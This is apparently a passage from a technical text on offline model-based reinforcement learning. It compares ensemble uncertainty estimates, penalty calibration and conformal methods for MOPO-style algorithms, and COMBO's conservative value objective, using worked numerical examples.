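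The ensemble standard deviation contains both parts. Its square equals the average of the $\sigma_i^2$, which reflects randomness, plus the variance of the $\mu_i$, which reflects disagreement. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) describes it as the standard deviation of the ensemble's mixture distribution. MBPO samples from this distribution when it picks a network at random for each step, so disagreement between the networks appears as noise in its rollouts. In an example from Frauenknecht and colleagues, rollouts of this kind greatly overstated the randomness of a simple random walk. They use only epistemic uncertainty to decide where to trust a model, which makes sense because randomness that the model predicts correctly is no reason to distrust it.

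The variance of log-likelihood comes from LOMPO, a method designed for camera images and presented in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020). It measures how much the log-likelihood of a single imagined next state varies across the networks. The leave-one-out divergence, which comes from an online method, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ between one network's Gaussian and a single Gaussian $P_{-i}$ that summarises all the others. It is zero when the two Gaussians are identical and grows as they separate.

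### Three networks at three points

Suppose the state is a single number and three networks make predictions at three state-action pairs. At each pair, all three predict the same standard deviation.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 1, 1, 1 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 0, 3, 6 |
| Predicted standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| True next state | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Error of the average prediction** | **0** | **3** | **0** |
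| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest pairwise disagreement | 0 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.13 | 2.45 |

For the last entry at C, the means average 3 and have a variance of $(9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6$. Adding $0.1^2$ and taking the square root gives 2.45.

None of the three estimates reflects the error at B. The average prediction is off by thirty predicted standard deviations, yet B is the safest of the three points when ranked by ensemble standard deviation. No formula in the first table contains the true next state, so every estimate would be the same if that state were 2 instead of 5.

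At A, MOPO subtracts $0.5\lambda$ from the reward even though the model's prediction is correct on average. If the environment is that random, the estimate describes the randomness well, but there is no model error to guard against.

Disagreement is high at C, although the average prediction is right. Whether this is a false alarm depends on how the algorithm chooses the next state in a rollout. An algorithm that uses the average prediction makes no error at C. MOPO instead picks a network at random, so about two in three of its imagined next states are off by roughly 3, while its own penalty at C is only $0.1\lambda$.

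The two likelihood-based estimates also miss B and are erratic at C. The variance of log-likelihood is 45,000 if the sampled next state is 3, the middle network's mean, and 585,000 if the sampled next state is 0. The leave-one-out divergence is 2.9 or 6.7, depending on whether the middle network or an outer one is left out. Lu and colleagues suspect this kind of sensitivity explains why the variance of log-likelihood tracked error poorly in their tests, and note that its designers meant it for latent models with better-behaved dynamics.

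Reducing three predictions to one number also discards the fact that each belongs to a consistent account of the world. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) divide epistemic uncertainty into a sample level, from missing coverage, and a model level, from being unable to tell which dynamics produced the log. They argue that the standard deviation of ensemble predictions captures only the sample level. If MOPO's networks disagreed about whether a wall exists, a rollout could block the cart at one step and let it through at the next, even though a real wall would be there both times.

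### Why networks agree on a wrong answer

Split each network's error into a part that all of them share and a part of its own:

$$\mu_i - s'_{\text{true}} = b + e_i, \qquad \sum_i e_i = 0$$

At B, $b = -3$ and the individual parts $e_i$ are 0, 0.1 and −0.1. At C, $b = 0$ and the $e_i$ are −3, 0 and 3. Disagreement depends only on the $e_i$, so it can be used as a proxy for model error only where $b$ is small. Frauenknecht and colleagues state this as an assumption, requiring that the networks have enough capacity and that the ensemble be an unbiased estimator within the region where the algorithm trusts it. Adding networks would give a more precise estimate of the spread of the $e_i$ but would not help estimate $b$.

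Networks share errors partly because they share data. Kidambi and colleagues train each network on the same log, but with different starting weights and a different order of training batches. Some ensembles also vary the data by training each network on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the log at random with replacement. Each sample contains about 63% of the log's distinct transitions, but if no logged run touched the wall, no sample includes contact with it.

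The networks in an ensemble usually share an architecture too, as the seven in MBPO do, so they may make similar predictions where there is a gap in the data. If the true dynamics change abruptly in that gap, as when a foot hits the ground, all seven may predict the same smooth change.

A third cause is feature collapse, in which a network maps inputs that are far apart to nearly the same internal features. Suppose a network's last layer receives the position $s$ only through $\tanh(s)$, a function that levels off. Because $\tanh(s)$ is 0.995 at position 3 and 1.000 at position 30, the network makes almost the same prediction at both. If every network in the ensemble levels off like this, they agree about as closely at 30 as at 3, even if the logged data contain no positions beyond 3.

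Collapse can be correct generalisation. On a uniform track, a move has the same effect at position 1,000 as at position 10, so a network can rightly ignore the difference. Lu and colleagues found that ensemble estimates detect errors better than they detect distance from the logged data. They suggest that model-based methods may owe their success to imagined transitions that are unfamiliar but accurate. However, agreement between ensemble members does not show whether they were right to ignore a difference.

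### Disagreement and inconsistency about values

An error in the next state matters only if it changes what the policy can earn from there. MOBILE (model-Bellman inconsistency penalised offline policy optimisation), a method from 2023, therefore measures disagreement about the Bellman target. It samples next states from each network, averages their Q-values, and takes the standard deviation of these averages across networks:

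$$u(s,a) = \gamma\, \mathrm{Std}_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_i,\; a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

Suppose that at C every next state below 4 has value 10 and every next state above 4 is a fall with value 0. The networks' predictions of 0, 3 and 6 then have values 10, 10 and 0, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the estimate is 4.2. If all three had value 10, the estimate would be 0 and the disagreement would carry no penalty. This estimate is closer than state disagreement to the quantity $G$ in MOPO's telescoping lemma, which is also a difference in value.

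MOBILE assumes that the Q-function is accurate at the imagined next states, but the log may have no data there to check it. It also misses errors that all the networks share. At B, all three networks predict a safe landing near 2, so the uncertainty estimate is 0, but the real next state is the fall at 5. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that sampling, with a feasible number of samples, estimates the mean and variance of the Bellman target poorly, and that the resulting noisy penalties interfere with training.

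Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VIPO*, compare the model with the log instead of comparing networks with each other. They estimate the value of the behaviour policy twice, once directly from logged transitions ($V_d$) and once from the learned model ($V_m$). An accurate model should make the two agree, so they add the squared gap, averaged over starting states, to the loss that trains the model:

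$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log P_\theta(s', r \mid s, a)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_0}\big[(V_d(s) - V_m(s))^2\big]$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the second term, not MOPO's penalty coefficient. The gap can reveal an error that every network shares if the behaviour policy encounters it and it changes the value. Errors about actions the old controllers never took don't affect the gap, because neither value involves those actions. Errors that raise the value can also cancel errors that lower it. The gap is computed for a whole model, so it doesn't score individual transitions. VIPO still uses MOBILE's penalty when it trains the policy.

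The comparison assumes that $V_d$ is accurate, which Chen and colleagues expect when the log covers nearly everything. In their tabular definition, a state with no logged transitions gets the value 0. Their error bound also requires the true environment to be among the candidate models, and it includes a term for error in $V_d$ caused by limited data. With such an error, even the true dynamics would incur a loss, and training would pull the model away from them.

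They also tested whether such estimates measure epistemic uncertainty, which should rise when data is removed. They trained models on logs with increasing shares of the data removed. The uncertainty estimates from MOPO's models did not rise as expected, while those from VIPO's models did.

### Distance to logged transitions

SUMO, a search-based estimate, does without ensemble disagreement. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, object that poorly trained networks give questionable uncertainty estimates, and they look up similar transitions in the log instead. Their estimate for an imagined transition is

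$$u(s,a,s') = \log\big(\lVert (s,a,s') - (s,a,s')_{k} \rVert + 1\big)$$

where $(s,a,s')_k$ is the $k$-th nearest logged transition.

One uncertainty estimate for a dynamics model is the logarithm of the distance from a point to the nearest transitions in the dataset. It comes from the cross-entropy between the model's dynamics and the true dynamics. Because the true dynamics are unknown, the derivation substitutes the dataset's dynamics, which give zero probability to any state-action pair outside the dataset. A standard estimator then infers the density of the dataset's transitions at a point from this distance, and dropping the constants leaves its logarithm. The estimate therefore measures divergence from the dataset, which equals divergence from the environment only to the extent that the dataset represents the environment.

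Including $s'$ in the search lets the estimate reflect prediction error when the log contains a similar transition. If the log contains the transition at B with its true outcome of 5, the imagined outcome of 2 is 3 away, and with $k = 1$ the estimate is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. The same search gives 0 for a correct prediction at A. When the log has nothing similar, SUMO's estimate reflects only unfamiliarity. For the cart's correctly predicted move from 1,000 to 1,001, with the nearest logged move going from 10 to 11, the estimate is 7.2, about five times the value for the real error at B. The search also relies on straight-line distance being meaningful across angles, speeds and torques, but changing their units can change which transitions count as neighbours.

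Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn the distance instead. In their method, GELATO, an encoder turns each state-action pair into a latent code $z$, a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the code into a prediction of the next state. Straight-line distance between codes is unreliable because codes can jump abruptly. They therefore measure the shortest path between two codes by how much the decoder's output changes along it:

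$$d(z_1, z_2) = \inf_{c} \int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(c(t))}{\partial t} \right\rVert dt, \qquad c(0) = z_1,\; c(1) = z_2$$

Here $f$ is the decoder and $c$ is a path between the codes. The uncertainty estimate is the average distance to the $k$ nearest logged pairs. For a Gaussian decoder, the expected form of this distance measure counts changes in both the predicted mean and the predicted standard deviation. If the mean rises steadily by 3 and the standard deviation by 4 along a one-dimensional path, the path has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, Tennenholtz and Mannor add a random transition step in latent space for aleatoric uncertainty and an ensemble of decoders for epistemic uncertainty.

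This measure solves the problem of units by using the learned model to determine which differences matter. The encoder and decoders learn from the same log as any other dynamics model, so feature collapse affects them too. If the encoder gives two very different state-action pairs the same code, the distance between them is zero. If no logged run touched the wall, the decoder's output changes smoothly from one side of it to the other, so the measured path across it is short.

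## Why uncertainty penalties are hard to calibrate

An uncertainty estimate can match model error in ranking, in scale or as an upper bound. Its ranking is correct if it is larger wherever the error is larger. Its scale is correct if it is about as large as the error. It is a valid upper bound if it is never smaller than the error. An estimate can meet one of these standards and fail the other two, as this example with four transitions shows:

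| | True error | A tenth of the error | The error squared | The errors shuffled | A constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Long stride | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Stumble | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Fall | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 1 |

Uncertainty estimates equal to a tenth of the model's error or to the error squared both rank the transitions correctly. The shuffled errors have the right scale on average but rank the transitions incorrectly. Of the four estimates, only the constant is an upper bound on the error, and it is useless as a penalty because it penalizes an ordinary step as much as a fall.

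MOPO's theorem needs an upper bound on the model's error at every state and action. In practice, people tune the penalty coefficient λ, which can correct a constant error in scale. If the estimate is ten times too small everywhere, a λ ten times larger makes up for it. But no λ can correct an estimate that is the square of the true error. If the true error is 0.1 on an ordinary step and 0.8 on a fall, λ must be at least 10 to cover the ordinary step, and the fall then carries a penalty of at least 6.4, eight times its error. A soft penalty therefore needs an estimate that is roughly proportional to the true error, because ranking the errors correctly is not enough.

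### What the log cannot show

Comparing the estimates with the actual errors on a held-back part of the log is an unreliable way to set λ, because those transitions come from the old controllers and the penalty matters where the learned policy departs from them. Suppose the estimate is exact for ordinary steps and ten times too small for stumbles, and 1% of logged transitions are stumbles. The ratio of error to estimate averages 1.09 over the log, which looks nearly perfect. For a policy that stumbles half the time, it averages 5.5. Lu and colleagues note that calibrating neural networks is notoriously difficult even without such a shift in distribution.

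Training also steers the policy towards places where the uncertainty estimate is too low. Suppose each model error $e$ adds $e$ to the imagined reward. The estimate is $0.5e$ at half of the places where the policy could exploit the model and $1.5e$ at the other half, so it is correct on average. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the policy gains $0.5e$ where the estimate is low and loses $0.5e$ where it is high, so it learns to go where the error is twice the estimate. Setting λ = 2 removes the gain but raises the penalty at the other places to $3e$, and a better policy may need to pass through them.

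The right λ also depends on the set-up. MOReL's estimate, the largest disagreement between any two networks, grows with the size of the ensemble even if no prediction gets worse. If the networks' predictions of a single number follow a Gaussian, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is 2.06 standard deviations for four networks and 3.47 for fifteen. A soft penalty based on this estimate would therefore need a λ about 40% smaller with fifteen networks than with four to have the same effect. Lu and colleagues found that all the estimates that take a maximum were unstable in this way, while the ensemble standard deviation changed least. The right λ also varies between robots, because their units and speeds differ, and with rollout length, because a longer rollout gives the policy more imagined states in which to find an error that the estimate misses.

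Even a perfect measure of one-step error would not show how much the error reduces return, and MOPO multiplies harmless and harmful errors by the same λ. Lin and colleagues attribute the problem to learning the dynamics model in a separate stage, independently of the objective of maximising value. This separation makes it hard to analyse how the model's uncertainty affects long-term reward.

### Testing the estimates on policies that exploit the model

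Researchers cannot use logged data alone to check uncertainty estimates outside that data, but they can check them with a simulator. Lu and colleagues did this in two ways for HalfCheetah and Hopper.

In the transfer experiments, an ensemble was trained on one D4RL dataset and tested on the other datasets for the same robot. For example, a model trained on data from a mediocre policy had to predict transitions from an expert. This tests the uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, but the policies that produced those data were not trained in the model, so they could not have learned to exploit its errors.

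In the other design, Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the model without a penalty, starting from four random seeds, and compared each policy's predicted return with its real one. They kept the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most and recorded their imagined rollouts. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the MuJoCo simulator to compute the true next state, and compared the model's squared prediction error with each uncertainty estimate.

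For each case, the table lists Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order, followed by Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Both are 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation.

| Estimate | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
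| Largest pairwise disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
| Variance of log-likelihood | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 / 0.11 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation of the ensemble standard deviation falls from 0.82 to 0.61 when the policies exploit the model, and the correlations for the estimates used by MOPO and MOReL fall by a similar amount. Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties need to better detect the errors that arise in offline training. But there is no such fall on Hopper, so exploitation does not always make the ranking worse.

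For the three better estimates, Pearson's correlation under exploitation is between 0.42 and 0.55, so a straight line accounts for only 18% to 30% of the variation in error (the square of the correlation). Multiplying an estimate by a positive constant changes neither correlation, so the table can't show whether the estimate has the right scale or is an upper bound on the error.

The exploitation test may also overstate how well the uncertainty estimate detects model errors. Its policies were trained without a penalty, so they learned to exploit model errors whether or not the estimate detected them. Training with MOPO's penalty favors exploiting the errors that the estimate misses.

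Lu and colleagues also tested how well the uncertainty estimates detect large model errors. Errors within a rollout tend to come in spikes, so they labelled every error above the 90th percentile as a spike and measured how well each estimate separated spikes from other transitions. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for the spike in 90% of random pairs of a spike and a non-spike. The figure was only 79% when the task was to detect transitions unusually far from the logged data, so the estimates track error better than they track distance from the data. For the most extreme 1% of errors, the figure was 93%, but because these errors are so rare, many of the flagged transitions were false alarms. Averaged over possible cut-offs, only about a quarter of the transitions flagged by the ensemble standard deviation were real spikes of this size.

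### Retuning the penalty

Yu and colleagues had mostly tried two values, 1 and 5, for both λ and the rollout horizon in *MOPO*. Lu and colleagues searched much more widely, using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting based on the results of earlier trials. Their search covered the type of uncertainty estimate, λ, the horizon (up to 50 steps) and the number of networks (up to 15). The MOPO scores below come from Lu and colleagues' own runs of the original method.

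| Dataset | Estimate chosen | Networks | λ | Horizon | MOPO | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | ensemble standard deviation | 10 | 6.64 | 12 | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | ensemble variance | 11 | 0.96 | 37 | 52.8 | 58.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium | ensemble variance | 12 | 5.92 | 6 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | largest predicted standard deviation | 7 | 4.56 | 5 | 67.6 | 104.2 |
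| Hopper random | ensemble standard deviation | 6 | 4.46 | 47 | 4.2 | 12.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | largest predicted standard deviation | 7 | 5.90 | 5 | 66.7 | 90.8 |
| Hopper medium | ensemble standard deviation | 7 | 37.28 | 42 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | largest predicted standard deviation | 12 | 39.08 | 43 | 24.9 | 105.8 |
| Walker2d random | ensemble variance | 10 | 0.21 | 12 | 13.6 | 21.7 |
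| Walker2d medium-replay | ensemble standard deviation | 13 | 2.48 | 47 | 37.6 | 65.8 |
| Walker2d medium | ensemble standard deviation | 8 | 5.28 | 14 | −0.1 | 79.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | ensemble standard deviation | 12 | 0.99 | 37 | 46.2 | 97.1 |
| **Average** | | | | | **34.2** | **65.2** |

The average score nearly doubled, and the gain was statistically significant on nine of the twelve datasets. The best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39. Part of that range comes from units, because a variance and a standard deviation differ in size. But on the six datasets where the search selected the ensemble standard deviation, λ still ranged from 0.99 to 37.28, and on Hopper alone it was about eight times larger for the medium data than for the random data. The individual values are noisy, since each trial used a single training run. Three of the chosen values are also below 1, although the paper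 gives the search range for λ as 1 to 100.

The search changed four settings at once, so the gain isn't due to λ alone. Ten of the twelve horizons are longer than MOPO's maximum of five steps on these datasets. Lu and colleagues argue that long rollouts work if the penalty is large enough at the error spikes, because long rollouts supply more data from the current policy.

The ensemble variance is essentially the square of the ensemble standard deviation, and the two rank transitions almost identically but give penalties of different shapes. The variance gave significant gains on HalfCheetah but never performed well on Hopper. Good ranking is therefore not enough for a soft penalty, and a shape that suits one robot can fail on another.

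The search judged each setting by the policy's true return in the simulator and took about 200 GPU hours per dataset. The score of 65.2 indicates what a penalty can achieve with well-chosen settings, but not that anyone could find those settings from logged data alone. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) call tuning against the simulator common practice in offline benchmarking and follow it themselves. In *COMBO*, Yu and colleagues object that it contradicts the main aim of offline reinforcement learning.

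Lu and colleagues also tried a more realistic procedure, using the ensemble standard deviation, ten networks and a horizon of 20 for all twelve datasets. An automatic rule adjusted λ during training to keep the average penalty at a target of 1 per step, and λ usually settled within 50 rounds. The procedure averaged 49.0, achieving just under half of the gain from the full search. It also beat MOPO's 34.2, even though MOPO was tuned separately for each dataset. Adding a second configuration and keeping the better result for each dataset raised the average to 57.8, but choosing the better result again requires the true return.

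The automatic rule corrects for the estimate's units, because doubling the estimate everywhere halves λ. For the same reason, it does not account for the overall size of the model's error. If a worse model had twice the error at every transition and the estimate correctly doubled, the rule would halve λ and the penalty would not change. Someone still has to choose the size of the average penalty. Ni and colleagues likewise divided their estimate by its average over the dataset, but the effect of λ still varied between datasets.

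### Would a better estimate help?

In *COMBO*, Yu and colleagues tested MOPO's uncertainty estimate on halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, the two tasks that require behaviour missing from the logged data. They rescaled the estimate and the true model error to between 0 and 1, then fitted a straight line to predict the error from the estimate. The estimate predicted the error poorly, and the researchers suggest that this might be the main reason why penalty-based methods did worse than COMBO on these tasks. They give no correlation figure, and the test does not show that the poor estimates caused the lower returns.

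An experiment in *MOPO* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Yu and colleagues replaced the uncertainty estimate with the model's true prediction error, taken from the simulator, and expected this to show the best performance their approach could achieve. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over training runs.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | halfcheetah-jump |
|---|---|---|
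| None | 6409.1 ± 429 | −980.8 ± 5625 |
| MOPO's estimate | 6405.8 ± 35 | 4016.6 ± 144 |
| True error | 6984.0 ± 148 | 3818.6 ± 136 |

Using the true error as the penalty raised the return by 9% on the medium-replay data and lowered it by 5% on the jumping task. Yu and colleagues read these small differences as evidence that their estimate works well. That reading is fair for the jumping task but less so for the medium-replay data, where the true error improved the average return and the estimate did not. They could not obtain the true error for the other two tasks, including ant-angle.

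These findings are compatible with Lu and colleagues' correlations. Under exploitation, MOPO's uncertainty estimate had a Pearson correlation with model error of 0.42 on HalfCheetah and 0.48 on Hopper, so a linear fit explained about a fifth of the variation in error. The estimate would look like a failure in a regression plot, even though it ranked transitions moderately well. The jumping and turning tasks also take the robots further from the data than the usual benchmark tasks, which probably makes prediction harder.

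A penalty may not need to be accurate as long as it keeps the policy away from the model's worst errors. On halfcheetah-jump, adding MOPO's rough estimate raised the average return by about 5,000, and replacing it with the true error changed the return by only 200. But the true error is not the ideal penalty either, because it measures distance between states rather than lost return. The comparison would also favour the estimate if the penalty weight λ was tuned for the estimate and then left unchanged. Sims and colleagues argue that penalties help mainly by correcting a problem other than model error. If so, their accuracy would matter even less.

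Good settings can matter as much as a perfect uncertainty estimate. Using the model's true error gave a return of 6984 on the medium-replay data, which is a D4RL score of 58.5. Lu and colleagues scored 58.0 on the same data with an ordinary ensemble estimate and better settings.

### The right order at the wrong scale

A correlation between estimated uncertainty and model error does not show whether the uncertainty has the right scale. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured scale directly, using the published dynamics model for the ANYmal robot from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. That method penalises disagreement among five predictors, and Singh compared this disagreement with the model's actual errors on 20 separate stretches of recorded walking.

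Disagreement ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps. Error tends to grow with time, so counting the steps would also rank errors to some extent, but disagreement did better.

The disagreement was far too small. If it were a correct Gaussian standard deviation, 68% of errors would be smaller than it. At the first step only 16% were, and reaching 68% required multiplying the disagreement by 6.6. That factor rose to 31 for forecasts up to 100 steps and to 42 for forecasts up to 368 steps. A larger λ can make up for a constant factor but not for one that grows along the rollout.

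For MOPO's theorem, the shortfall at the first step matters more than its growth over long forecasts, because the theorem concerns the error of one further prediction from whatever state the rollout has reached. Singh's long forecasts also include drift from earlier steps, which, as Singh acknowledges, a one-step estimate isn't meant to measure. The first-step shortfall shows that the disagreement is not an upper bound on the error even before any drift. Yet λ = 1 gave good policies in the original work, so a penalty can evidently be useful without being a bound. Singh trained no policies and studied one robot with one gait, so how much the shortfall harms a policy remains unknown.

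Part of the miscalibration comes from the ensemble's design. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they also share many errors. They all receive the same averaged state at every forecast step, which keeps their predictions from diverging. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own previous prediction, the share of errors within one standard deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, still less than half of what it should be.

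MOPO's own estimate would fail completely on this model. Each predictor also outputs a standard deviation σ, but σ was 1,827 times smaller than the error at the first step. Singh found the reason in the training loss, which draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and squares its distance from the true next state $y$. For a predicted mean $\mu$, the expected loss is

$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

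Some training losses are smallest when the predicted standard deviation σ is 0, however inaccurate the predicted mean is. Minimizing such a loss pushes σ toward 0 even where the model is wrong. MOPO avoids this problem by training its networks with maximum likelihood. Two models that differ only in their training loss can therefore need very different values of the penalty weight λ.

### Conformal calibration

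Statisticians have a standard way to correct the scale of an uncertainty estimate, called split conformal prediction. It needs a set of $n$ transitions that the model has not trained on. For each one, compute the ratio of the actual error $e_i$ to the estimate $u_i$, and sort the ratios. Then choose a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$ and let $q$ be the ratio in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 transitions and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest ratio. For a new transition with error $e$ and estimate $u$,

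$$P(e \le q\,u) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This holds for any model and any error distribution if the new transition is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

A learned policy breaks that condition by design, since it produces transitions unlike those in the log. Even if the condition held, the guarantee would be too weak for MOPO. It allows the bound to fail on 10% of transitions, and optimization will steer the policy toward those failures if they raise its estimated return. No finite $q$ computed from a sample can guarantee that the bound always holds.

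Rollouts add another difficulty because successive steps depend on one another. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that the standard method must be adapted for time series. The simplest adaptation divides the allowed failure rate among the steps. Keeping the chance of any failure in 100 steps below 10% then requires a failure rate of at most 0.1% per step, and therefore at least 999 calibration examples. The paper uses a tighter method that bounds whole trajectories.

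Singh tried a similar correction on the ANYmal model, with a separate factor for each forecast length. When fitted on nine recorded episodes and tested on the tenth, it brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to the correct 68%. But at 100 steps, only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a Gaussian. Large errors, which a policy can exploit most, were too common for any rescaling to fix. The published model may also have been trained on these episodes. For models that Singh trained and then tested on new episodes, the correction met its target in only 72 of 180 cases, though the average was about right.

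Other recent work applies conformal methods to learned dynamics for safe control and faces the same lack of data. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates the one-step error of a model that works on compressed images. It also calibrates the boundary of a region that contains most of the held-out data, because its safety argument depends on the system staying where the calibration applies. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses data from places that look similar, so a car that has driven fast on several icy roads could estimate its uncertainty on a new one. The guarantee extends to unseen environments only if places that look similar have similar dynamics. *UNIQ* (2026) applies conformal calibration to offline reinforcement learning, but it calibrates values in a model-free method, not the penalty for dynamics uncertainty.

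Another response is to postpone the choice of λ until real feedback is available. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOPO's uncertainty estimate but argues that a fixed penalty needs careful tuning. Its method, HiP3, treats high predicted return and low uncertainty as separate goals and trains a range of policies that balance them differently. When the robot later collects new data, HiP3 chooses among these policies according to the state. This helps engineers who can run a trial period after offline training. Engineers with only a log would still have to pick one policy without knowing which balance is right.

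## COMBO: conservative values on model rollouts

If nobody can calibrate an uncertainty penalty from logged data, a model-based method might do better without one. COMBO (conservative offline model-based policy optimisation), by Yu and colleagues, keeps MOPO's dynamics model and short rollouts but drops its reward penalty. Instead, it lowers the Q-values of state-action pairs generated by the model, much as CQL lowers the values of unseen actions in logged states.

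### Objective and training loop

COMBO updates the Q-function by solving

$$\min_Q\; \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_f}\big[(Q(s,a) - y(s,a))^2\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of pairs that the current policy visits inside the model, $D$ is the log and $y$ is the Bellman target. The bracket pushes values down on rollouts and up on logged data, with strength $\beta$. The squared term fits the Bellman targets on a mixture in which a fraction $f$ of the transitions is real. If $d(s,a)$ is the frequency of a pair in the log and the current policy generates the rollouts, the mixture is

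$$d_f(s,a) = f\,d(s,a) + (1-f)\,\rho(s,a)$$

CQL's loss has the same form as COMBO's, but CQL computes both the Bellman error and the conservative penalty only on logged states. COMBO extends both terms to states generated by the learned model. If a rollout contains a stumble that is absent from the logged data, COMBO lowers the Q-values there and also trains the Q-function on a Bellman target for the recovery.

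COMBO's training loop is the offline form of MBPO, except that it uses the objective above, instead of the plain Bellman update, to train the Q-function on logged and model-generated transitions.

### The penalty in a table of values

As with CQL, the minimum has a closed form when each entry of a table can move freely. A single pair contributes

$$\beta\,\big[\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)\big]\,Q(s,a) + \tfrac12\, d_f(s,a)\,\big[Q(s,a) - y(s,a)\big]^2$$

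to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

Suppose a walking robot has only three state-action pairs, and $f = 0.5$:

| Pair | $\rho$ | $d$ | $d_f$ | Change to the value | Share of real data in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recovery from a stumble | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | lowered by 2β | 0% |
| short step | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | raised by 0.67β | 67% |
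| normal step | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | raised by 0.13β | 53% |

The average value over the rollouts falls by 0.24β, and the average over the log rises by the same amount.

For any pair that is absent from the log, $d = 0$ and $\rho$ cancels, which leaves

$$\beta\,\frac{\rho}{(1-f)\,\rho} = \frac{\beta}{1-f}$$

A pair that the policy visits once in a thousand steps therefore gets the same penalty as one it visits constantly. The penalty is 2β at $f = 0.5$ and 5β at $f = 0.8$, and it is the largest COMBO can apply for a given $f$. Tabular CQL has no such limit for an action missing from the log, because that action has no Bellman target, whereas COMBO's model supplies one.

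Since the target is $y = r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, keeping a Q-value below it has the same effect as subtracting the difference from the reward. In the tabular case, COMBO is therefore a reward-penalty method, like MOPO. MOPO subtracts $\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ estimates the model's error. COMBO subtracts a quantity that depends only on how often $(s,a)$ occurs in the rollouts and in the logged data, not on the model's accuracy.

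### Penalising error and penalising lack of data

For the robot at the edge of the gravel, staying on the familiar slope is worth 50. Crossing takes three steps on gravel, each with a chance $q$ of falling that the model overlooks, and then earns a reward of 1 per step on the far side. If the log contains only the slope, a policy that stays there has $\rho = d$ and no penalty, while a policy that crosses has a penalty of 2β on every step from then on, or 200β in total at $\gamma = 0.99$. The table gives the value of crossing, assuming a perfect estimate of the model's error for MOPO and $f = 0.5$ for COMBO.

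| $q$ | In reality | MOPO | COMBO, β = 0.1 | COMBO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 78.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.05 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 78.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.20 | 50.9 | 39.7 | 78.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.50 | 13.0 | −48.5 | 78.5 | −1.5 |

COMBO's columns are constant because its penalty does not depend on $q$. With β = 0.1 the robot crosses even when it will probably fall, and with β = 0.5 it stays put even when the model is perfect. The far side matters more here than the gravel, because MOPO stops subtracting a penalty once the robot is back where the model is accurate, while COMBO keeps penalizing the robot for as long as it is outside the log.

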